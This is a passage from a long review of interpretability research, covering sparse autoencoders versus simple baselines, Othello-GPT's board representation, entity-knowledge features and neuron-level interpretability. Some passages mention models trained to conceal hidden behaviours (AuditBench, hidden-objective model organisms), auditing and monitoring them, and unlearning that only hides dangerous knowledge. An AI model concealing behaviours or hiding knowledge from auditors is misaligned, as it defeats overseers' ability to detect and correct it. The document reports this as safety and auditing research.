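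*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied both kinds of tool to the same activations and found that their descriptions shared only a minority of concepts. Monitors that read the natural language autoencoder's text were somewhat better at picking out the true account.

### The case against the yardstick

The blogger Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that interpretability research is judged by two standards, whether researchers have learned something about how a model works and whether a chosen number has improved. Yogesh fears that when a field tries to keep both, only the second survives, because it is easier to assess. Researchers would then put extra effort into studying internals, compete against methods that don't require that effort, and drop whatever loses, even when it taught them something.

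Yogesh thinks NLAs may fail on both counts. They do not explain the mechanism, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the text, and a monitor built on them might report thoughts the model never had. The first complaint is fair, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say much the same. In the second, Yogesh underrates the result of the auditing game, where a clue was valuable even if some of its details were wrong, because the agent could test it.

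DeepMind's team partly answers Yogesh's worry. It considers comparison with baselines crucial for projects that offer a new method, but thinks researchers who offer understanding can instead test a surprising prediction and use baselines only for context. The team also thinks that most of the field's contributions to safety are methods, since facts about today's models seldom matter directly for future ones. On its own view, the stricter test therefore applies to most safety work, where Yogesh's worry still stands.

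AuditBench shows that comparing methods with a simple baseline can also mislead, because the result can depend on which models are tested. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training to conceal it, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who tested only the first group would have chosen a tool that was of little use on the second, and nobody knows which group future models will resemble.

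Researchers also disagree about how long to wait for a new method to prove useful. Marks's essay imagines Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, having to justify his work to the head of the telephone company that employed him. Marks thinks Shannon should point to a problem that nobody else could solve, even a toy one. One reader thought Shannon should instead appeal to the theory's elegance, seeing it as the best sign that the theory would prove useful well beyond telephones. Another participant replied that plenty of elegant mathematics has no use, and that a first application is better evidence than elegance.

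This dispute reflects a disagreement about how usefulness grows with understanding. Marks suspects that a complete and precise account of a model would be little more useful than a vague one, so if interpretability will ever be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already. On that view, losing to a text search today is a bad sign for the future. Gao's comparison to a debugger suggests the opposite, because a debugger that misreports a program's state may be of very little use until it is accurate.

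## Open-ended feature discovery or targeted hypotheses

To compare methods on a task, researchers must first choose the task, which requires knowing roughly what to look for. In unsupervised discovery, they instead list what a model represents before asking a specific question, mainly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In targeted work, they start with a hypothesis, such as "this model keeps track of the chessboard", and build a dataset or a contrasting pair of prompts to test it.

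The best argument for discovery is that nobody can label examples of a concept they have never thought of. If a model treats some users as trustworthy because of a cue that no researcher suspects, no one will train a probe for it. The best argument for targeted work is that researchers with a clear hypothesis can say in advance which results would count against it. They may also be able to test it with only a linear probe or a steering vector, which take little compute. Google DeepMind's team sees a use for both. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery but advises researchers to build a dataset once they know what they want to study.

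### Names the model knows

One of the team's examples of discovery is the project on false answers that also illustrated its final check for exploratory work. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the names in between. They then ran SAEs on the activations at the last token of each name and scored every feature by

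$$s = \min_t \left(f_t^{\text{known}} - f_t^{\text{unknown}}\right)$$

where *f<sub>t</sub>* is the share of names of type *t* on which the feature is active. A feature active on 90% of known cities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8 for cities, but if it manages only 0.3 for songs, its overall score is 0.3. The researchers repeated this with the two groups reversed to find features for unknown names.

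The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine". As a further check, the researchers tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were active more often on these songs, and the features for known names less often.

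The SAEs came from the base version of Gemma, but the steering test used the chat version, which Google had trained to decline questions it could not answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the "unknown" direction to the activations, Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost every time. When they changed the model's weights so that no component could write in that direction, refusals became much rarer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model give false answers. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, while the steered model supplied false details.

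Adding the "unknown" direction also made the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name attend less to it, even when the model knew the name. The effects on refusal were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was about twice the size of the activations, so it shows that the direction can control refusal but not how much it normally does. The change to the weights is better evidence of the direction's normal role because it adds nothing to the activations.

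This project was less open-ended than the word "discovery" suggests. The published method selected the features using names labelled as known or unknown, although DeepMind's simplified history describes the researchers finding them by chance. With the same labels, the researchers could have computed a direction without an SAE by subtracting the average activations for unknown names from those for known names. The SAE probably helped mainly by suggesting that such a direction existed. DeepMind's team says the project mattered more as evidence that SAEs are useful for exploring than for its findings about invented facts.

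### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to produce legal moves without seeing a board. The researchers suspected that the model was tracking the board internally, so they trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, did well.

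This was a problem for researchers who expected models to represent features as directions. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda looked through the model's neurons and noticed that some were active on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white piece on one square and a black piece on another on odd moves, with the colours reversed on even moves. Nanda concluded that the model represented pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of by colour, which makes sense for a model that predicts both players' moves.

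A little algebra shows why the linear probes had failed. Let *k* be 1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let *p* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The model stores

$$m = k\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = m\,p$$

A probe has to multiply two quantities to recover a piece's colour, but a linear probe can only add them. For the same black piece, *m* is 1 on one move and −1 on the next, so no single direction represents "black".

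Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes with the new labels:

| Method | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing each square's most common state | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
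| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

To check that the model uses this information, the researchers also changed the owner of a piece by pushing the activations towards "mine" or "yours" for that square. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it, compared with 0.12 for Li's more complicated method.

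The researchers needed a lot of prior knowledge for this. They knew the rules, so they could calculate the true state of every square in the 3.5 million games they used to train the probes. They also hypothesized that the model tracked the board, and they had to label the squares "mine" and "yours" to match how the model represented them. Only the labeling came from exploring the model, though DeepMind's team counts the Othello result as a discovery too. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that linear probes on chess-playing models also worked only with "mine" and "yours". Researchers who study ordinary language models rarely have a comparably complete record to check against.

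### Concepts as answers

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attributed the mixed record of SAEs to differences in the tasks. In the probing and steering tests where SAEs lost to simple baselines, researchers named a concept and then tried to detect or produce it. In the successes, researchers used SAEs to find concepts they had not specified beforehand, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many people engage with it, or what a model represents while it plans a rhyme. Peng and colleagues concluded that SAEs are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, even if other tools are better for acting on known ones.

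"Unknown" here means only that the researcher cannot say in advance which concept will answer the question. For example, an editor may understand surprise without knowing that surprising headlines attract more readers. In the headline study, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly.

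Peng and colleagues explain the difference partly by how much errors matter. When an SAE's reconstruction loses information, the loss directly harms a detector that relies on it. But in discovery, researchers can check the SAE's suggestions without using the SAE. For example, if they suspect that headlines about protests do well, they can label the headlines themselves and count.

That check exposes false discoveries but not missed ones. Researchers can rarely count the misses, but they can in Othello because they know what there is to find. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* recounts an earlier attempt to find single SAE features that each identified the state of one square, which succeeded for only 33 of 192 possible states. Someone exploring Othello-GPT with that SAE one feature at a time would have seen only a small part of a board that linear probes can read almost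 perfectly. The post proposes testing whether the features can reconstruct the board together. This measures more fairly how much information an SAE keeps, but it helps less with discovery, because an explorer would not know which features to combine.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that SAEs separated Othello-GPT's features more cleanly than linear probes, which mainly found whatever helped with classification. This finding is more favourable to SAEs, but the two are compatible, since a dictionary can contain many clear features and still omit the ones a researcher wants.

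### Comparing datasets and models

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after most of the results were available, so later studies are a better test of it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE to study text instead of the model that reads it. They passed each document through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest activation of each of about 61,500 features that had descriptions. To compare two collections of documents, they looked for features that appeared in a much larger share of one than of the other. A language model turned the largest differences into hypotheses, and another checked them against the documents.

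Using this method, the researchers found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. When a riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket, Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket earlier. The SAE method found larger differences on average than two methods that relied on language models alone, which cost two to eight times as much. The SAE method costs less partly because researchers can process each model's answers once and then compare them with any number of others.

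This supports the first half of Peng's proposal, that SAEs are good at discovery, but another of Jiang's experiments complicates the second half. When users searched for texts with a property they had named in advance, SAEs generally matched or beat the alternatives. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a standard search returned a text about loops, while the SAE method returned a text that repeated itself. Peng and colleagues had allowed for such successes with known concepts.

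Other researchers have extended the approach. *LatentDiff* (2026) uses SAEs to compare collections of millions of images. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models, to look for differences between models with different architectures. Some earlier comparisons of such models produced only a single number for how different they were.

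The strongest challenge to Peng's proposal so far is that discovery may not need an SAE at all. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) stored about 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B, each with its surrounding text. To interpret a new activation, an AI agent retrieves similar ones, guesses what their texts have in common and averages some of the retrieved activations to get a direction. It then removes that direction from the new activation and searches again.

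An agent called HARP had to name five main concepts in the average activation of a passage. If its first search returns texts about music, the next may return texts about chart positions or record producers. HARP's answers covered roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the content as those from an SAE or an activation oracle. The SAE's descriptions were often vague.

HARP's success shows that researchers can discover concepts without training a dictionary. But describing one passage is a different task from finding a small difference between thousands of documents, so the result does not contradict Jiang's. HARP did poorly on summaries of laws until Balasubramanian and Feizi added other legal documents to its store. They present the ability to add documents as an advantage over an SAE, which would need retraining. But they knew which documents to add because they knew what the test was about,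 and someone exploring an unfamiliar model might not notice that the store lacked relevant documents.

### How each approach misleads

A feature's description can make it look more reliable than it is. A language model wrote each of Jiang's descriptions from ten phrases that activated the feature and ten that did not. Such a small sample can easily miss exceptions, including those caused by feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. A feature for animals might then not activate on dogs. Jiang and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of the 200 most relevant features before comparing models, and they list absorption among their method's weaknesses.

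A badly chosen test can also make an SAE look better than it is. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, an SAE on the first layer of a chess model had an F1 score of only 0.01 at reconstructing the board. This was expected, since that layer contains very little information about the board. When the researchers also counted pieces that had not moved from their starting squares, the score rose to 0.52, because the SAE could get most of an early position right just from how far the game had progressed.

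In targeted work, a flexible enough probe can confirm a hypothesis by doing the computation itself. For example, a powerful probe could read the list of moves from Othello-GPT's activations and work out the board. The usual control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that the original non-linear probes had an error rate of 26.2% on a random network and 1.7% on the trained one. The trained network had therefore learned something, but 74% accuracy would not have been evidence of it, because the probes did about that well on the random network.

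Even a correct hypothesis can draw attention away from other mechanisms. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg expected Othello-GPT to compute the board state before the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Editing its internal representation of the board still changed its moves, so the researchers suggested that it also used simpler shortcuts late in the game. Their board probes could not identify those shortcuts.

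Targeted hypotheses are hardest to use when the researcher lacks the right concept. Someone who tried only the concepts "black" and "white" would have concluded that Othello-GPT stored the board in a non-linear form. According to Nanda, before a linear representation was found, Chris Olah predicted that there was one, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on the original study, expected the representation to be truly non-linear. Unsupervised methods reduce this problem but do not remove it, because a person or a language model still has to recognise what a feature means.

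### From a surprise to a test

In practice, projects often start with exploration and then test what it suggests. Nanda went from a puzzling neuron to new labels, a probe and an edit of the board in about 20 hours of work. Jiang and colleagues took a similar approach to 10,000 of the examples used to train the language model Tulu-3, looking for pairs of features that often occurred together although their descriptions had little in common. They found that features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the questions often occurred with a feature for "hope" in the answers.

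Many answers to mathematics problems in the texts contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which explained the connection. A language model asked to find correlations in the same data had missed this. Models don't necessarily learn every pattern in their training data, so the researchers tested Tulu-3 on new questions that varied the suspected triggers one at a time. Tulu-3 used the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a named character. It sometimes did so even in programming questions, while a related model without this training never did. The researchers needed the SAE only to notice the pattern, and could test it by counting how often the phrase appeared.

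## Whether full understanding of a large network is possible

A researcher can explain why a model adds "I hope it is correct" to its answers and still know almost nothing about the rest of the network. Until recently, most measurements supported the view that a complete account was out of reach. But in 2026, several groups reported that neurons, which much of the field had given up on, are far easier to interpret than researchers had believed.

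### The evidence for pessimism

Making SAEs larger has not eliminated their reconstruction error. Even with 34 million features, Anthropic's largest SAE may have left as much as 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained. To measure the effect of this error, researchers can replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that with one of the best SAEs of the time inserted at a single layer, a model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers, which could make predictions even worse.

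A common way of reporting results hides this. Suppose a model's loss, or prediction error, is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers set a layer's activations to zero, and is 2.5 with an SAE. The SAE has "recovered" 9.5 of the 10 lost points, or 95%. But if loss falls with training compute *C* in proportion to *C*<sup>−α</sup>, the model now performs like one trained with compute *C′*, where

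$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L'}{L}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

With *L* = 2.0, *L′* = 2.5 and an illustrative α of 0.05, the ratio is about 0.01, so 99% of the training is in effect wasted. Gao agreed in a reply that the usual score gives misleadingly large numbers. Nanda also agreed, but noted that the right curve for a given model is hard to find, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

Self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, can hide a component's importance. In a hypothetical example, component A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and component B adds 1. If B's contribution rises to 3 whenever A is missing, removing A lowers the total only from 4 to 3, so A appears to contribute 1 point instead of 3. Researchers could remove components in pairs, but a model with a million components has about 500 billion pairs, and some backups involve more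 than two components.

Both problems fit Google DeepMind's picture of a network as a readable core with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They do not prove it, since an SAE may be a poor tool that fails even on a well-organised network.

### Cammarata's reading of the old evidence

Researchers had turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes one language-model neuron that responded only to French, but another that responded to six unrelated word sequences. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons were not "a natural unit for human understanding". In the small model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project started by Nick Cammarata found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable even by its most generous measure.

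Cammarata now thinks the field misread its best-known examples. Cammarata says InceptionV1's neuron for cats and the fronts of cars detects a V shape they share. When Cammarata and Olah found a car feature apparently spread across dog neurons, they assumed that later neurons recovered it from those dog neurons. Cammarata has since concluded that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

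Newly trained networks provide better evidence. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is strong evidence against the usual explanation for InceptionV1's mixed neurons, which is that networks combine unrelated concepts when they have too few neurons to represent them separately. If that were right, the smallest versions should have had the most mixed neurons. These results cover one family of image models, however, and do not settle the question for language models.

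For the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from old ones. During training, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history makes the mixture less arbitrary, but a researcher who wants to predict when the neuron will activate still has to discover each thing it responds to.

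Cammarata's claim about language models depends on how their neurons work. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the incoming activations *x*:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The first factor is a gate, which is close to zero when *g · x* is strongly negative. The second factor can have either sign. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector *w* to the residual stream, the list of numbers that all layers share. If *g · x* is 4 and *u · x* is −2, *a* is about −7.9, so the neuron subtracts about 7.9 times *w*. Positive and negative activations can therefore have different functions, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole".

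In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on whether the researcher includes weaker activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Some neurons appeared to have a second job only because the audit tool looked just at earlier text. A Titanic neuron, for instance, seemed to have unrelated uses until Cammarata noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat".

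Counting poles also makes the result look cleaner, since a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles. This is a reasonable way to study the network because the sign distinguishes the two functions. But it makes the 90% not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, which also came from a different model and different tools. Cammarata advises against treating the 90% as precise.

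### Keeping 320 neurons of 4,096

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed Cammarata's essay with a technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small networks, called experts, while one shared expert processes every token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. At each token, the researchers kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations, set the other 92.2% to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

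Deleting the weak activations is a useful test because a network could store a lot of overlapping information in them. By the same illustrative formula as before, a 2.9% higher loss is equivalent to losing about 44% of the training compute. That is substantial, but much less than Bushnaq reported for SAEs, even though the researchers deleted neurons in every layer at once. The comparison is rough, since the models differ and the shared expert stayed intact. Researchers would also still have to explain the remaining neurons.

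To explain a neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This approach can show that a neuron serves the same function in two dissimilar texts, which a list of the texts alone might not reveal. Some neurons were still polysemantic.

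AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text is seldom about the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions also let a model write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

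These tests come close to the measure of progress Gao proposed for ambitious work. They are also better evidence than a readability score, which random networks can match. But the descriptions work best for the strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. They used the neurons to trace circuits without training a dictionary.

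### Anthropic's return to neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, re-examined the old objections in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron outputs as well as what activates it. They used the Jacobian lens to translate a neuron's output vector into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". An automated description based on when the neuron is active had not mentioned the name.

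In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. This supports Cammarata, but it doesn't show that each neuron represents only one concept, because a neuron could mean one thing in a recipe and another in a legal contract without ever contributing both together. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that their meaning stayed roughly the same in most layers, so researchers can compare neurons from different parts of a network more easily than they had thought.

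Factual knowledge was less concentrated. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, as one would expect if a model has several routes to the same answer. But the neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Redundancy therefore makes it difficult to remove a fact or to say which neuron is responsible for it, but it doesn't make the neurons unreadable.

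*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons with trained tools on safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their descriptions, the texts that activated them and their output words.

| Task | How the neurons did |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
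| Steering behaviour | About as well as trained methods |
| Auditing fine-tuned models | Helped an auditor find hidden behaviours |

For the audits, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original and found that fine-tuning had reused existing functions. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining neurons helped show how. An auditor can use neurons without training a dictionary or labelling examples, so neurons are worth trying even where a trained tool would do slightly better.

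### The replies

MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata soon after the essay appeared in October. According to a summary of its report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Christopher Potts thought the essay offered little beyond a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

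All three spoke before the November studies, which have weakened Potts's complaint that the essay is just a hunch. Hilton's and Nanda's objections still apply, because an interpretable neuron is only a small part of an explanation. Cammarata told the magazine that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether Goodfire's sparsity result holds in other models. They measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep at every token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rose about twentyfold.

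| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These results mean that a full explanation of one prediction gets longer as models grow, even though larger models are sparser. They are compatible with the claim that single neurons are readable. The Qwen model that Goodfire studied also looks less sparse when the shared expert is included. Under Goodfire's rule, it keeps about 18% of its active neurons, though inneratom-ai found that 12% are enough if the neurons are ranked in a single list.

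The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. Each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it, and these tend to be similar. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard grouping algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

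testingthewaters objected that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used, since an explanation of familiar behaviour may fail in new situations. The post suggests trying jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Safety researchers have particular reason to want these tests, because they worry most about unusual inputs.

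Neurons are not the best unit of explanation in every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, and its design may explain the result, but a future design could also make neurons harder to interpret.

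### Why readable parts may not be enough

Knowing what every neuron does may not be enough to explain a model's output. For example, knowing that a neuron adds "John" does not explain why the model chose John over Matthew. That choice depends on which other neurons were active, how strongly, and what the attention heads copied from earlier in the text. Attention heads and the residual stream that connects the layers are not neurons, so an account of every neuron would leave them out. On Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, called MLP layers fairly tractable already but expected researchers to need parameter decomposition for attention and another tool for the residual stream.

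Small errors also accumulate. Suppose a chain of reasoning runs through ten neurons and a researcher has a 90% chance of interpreting each one correctly. If the mistakes are independent, the researcher interprets the whole chain correctly only 35% of the time. Tigges and colleagues reported their 73% figure for one neuron at a time. Replacing all the neurons with simulated ones at once would be a much stricter test.

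Average loss is also a poor way to find rare failures. If deleting the weak activations added 10 to the loss on one token in a million, the average would rise by only 0.00001. A dangerous behaviour that depended on those activations could disappear from the simplified model without noticeably changing the average, and researchers would then be explaining a model that lacks the behaviour they were looking for.

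A full account would also be too long for any person to hold in mind. The figures from inneratom-ai imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Describing both poles of each neuron, at 20 words per pole, would take more than 50 million words, without covering any of the connections. People could still search such a catalogue, and AI agents could test parts of it.

### What would change if Cammarata is right

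If ordinary training already gave most concepts their own place in the network, researchers seeking full understanding would spend less time training dictionaries and more time studying the network itself. Cammarata wants them to trace neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments on a large scale. OpenAI's weight-sparse models would lose part of their purpose, although they would still have far fewer connections to trace. The Alignment Research Center would still need a way to calculate how the parts behave together.

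Researchers in the pragmatic camp would have less to change. They could add neurons to the quick methods they try first, especially when they want to know how fine-tuning has changed a model. Lindsey wants Anthropic's team to investigate the causes of real misbehaviour, and a method that needs no labelled examples is well suited to that. But DeepMind's team judges reverse engineering by whether it does better than other methods on an important task. So far, neurons have only matched trained methods at steering and have usually done worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. To change the team's mind, ambitious researchers would probably have to use neurons to predict a failure that probes, prompting and ordinary testing had all missed.

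## Toy models or production models

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. One of the networks the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026 has 16, and ARC could not fully explain it either. Some researchers conclude that the field should work on small networks until they are easy to explain. Others would rather study the models people use and accept partial explanations.

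Between these extremes lie several other kinds of model:

| Kind of model | Example | What researchers know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Toy network | A network that stores invented features | The true features |
| Small network with one task | Othello-GPT | The right answer to every input |
| Small language model | GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's weight-sparse models | The weights, but no list of features |
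| Model organism | A Llama model with a hidden objective | The trait that researchers trained in |
| Deployed model | Claude, Gemini | Mainly how it behaves |

### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues invented the features for their toy networks, so they knew exactly what each network had to store. A feature was a number that was usually 0 and otherwise lay between 0 and 1. The network had to compress a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and then recover it:

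$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{\top}h + b)$$

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store them in opposite directions, with *W* = (1, −1) and no bias, so that *h* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> and

$$x_1' = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad x_2' = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1)$$

If the features are (0.8, 0), then *h* is 0.8 and the network recovers (0.8, 0) exactly. If they are (0, 0.5), then *h* is −0.5 and the network recovers (0, 0.5). It fails only when both features are active at once, so (0.8, 0.5) becomes (0.3, 0).

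The network could instead give one feature the whole dimension and always guess the average for the other. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability *p*, independently of the other. The average squared errors are then

$$\text{sharing: } \frac{p^2}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{not sharing: } \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Sharing is four times worse if both features are always active, but about 19 times better if each is active 5% of the time. When Elhage and colleagues varied how rare the features were, the trained networks switched abruptly between the two solutions. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all of them were common. It stored four, in opposite pairs, when each was absent 80% of the time, and all five, in a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

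Networks could also compute with overlapping features. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons per feature, but a network with 40 neurons learned to approximate it for more than 40 features when the features were rare enough. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how much of this applied to real networks, and suspected that the neat geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

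### Addition by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, just as 10 plus 3 is 1 on a clock with 12. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and soon memorised them, but it started to get unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This kind of delayed generalisation is called grokking.

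The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle α = 2π*ka*/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine, and *b* becomes β in the same way. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two angles using school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

A similar identity gives the sine of the sum. For every possible answer *c*, the output layer rotates back by the angle for *c* and adds up the results over five frequencies:

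$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k \in \{14,\,35,\,41,\,42,\,52\}} \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency does not separate the answers well. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 is 112/113 of a full turn from the right one and scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, that answer scores 1.4, while the right one scores 5.

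Repeating patterns in the activations suggested this algorithm to the researchers, who then tested it in several ways. They could reproduce the matrix that connects neurons to answers almost perfectly from ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. A simple formula with a single frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons with the formula raised the network's loss by 3% without affecting its accuracy. Removing the ten directions made the network do worse than guessing, while removing all the other frequencies from its output cut the loss by 70%. This last result is strong evidence for the explanation, because it shows that the parts the explanation left out were making the network slightly worse.

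The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues understand grokking. The rotation circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the training method's penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. But the researchers had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen, so Segerie's doubts about forecasting still apply.

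### What carried over to larger models

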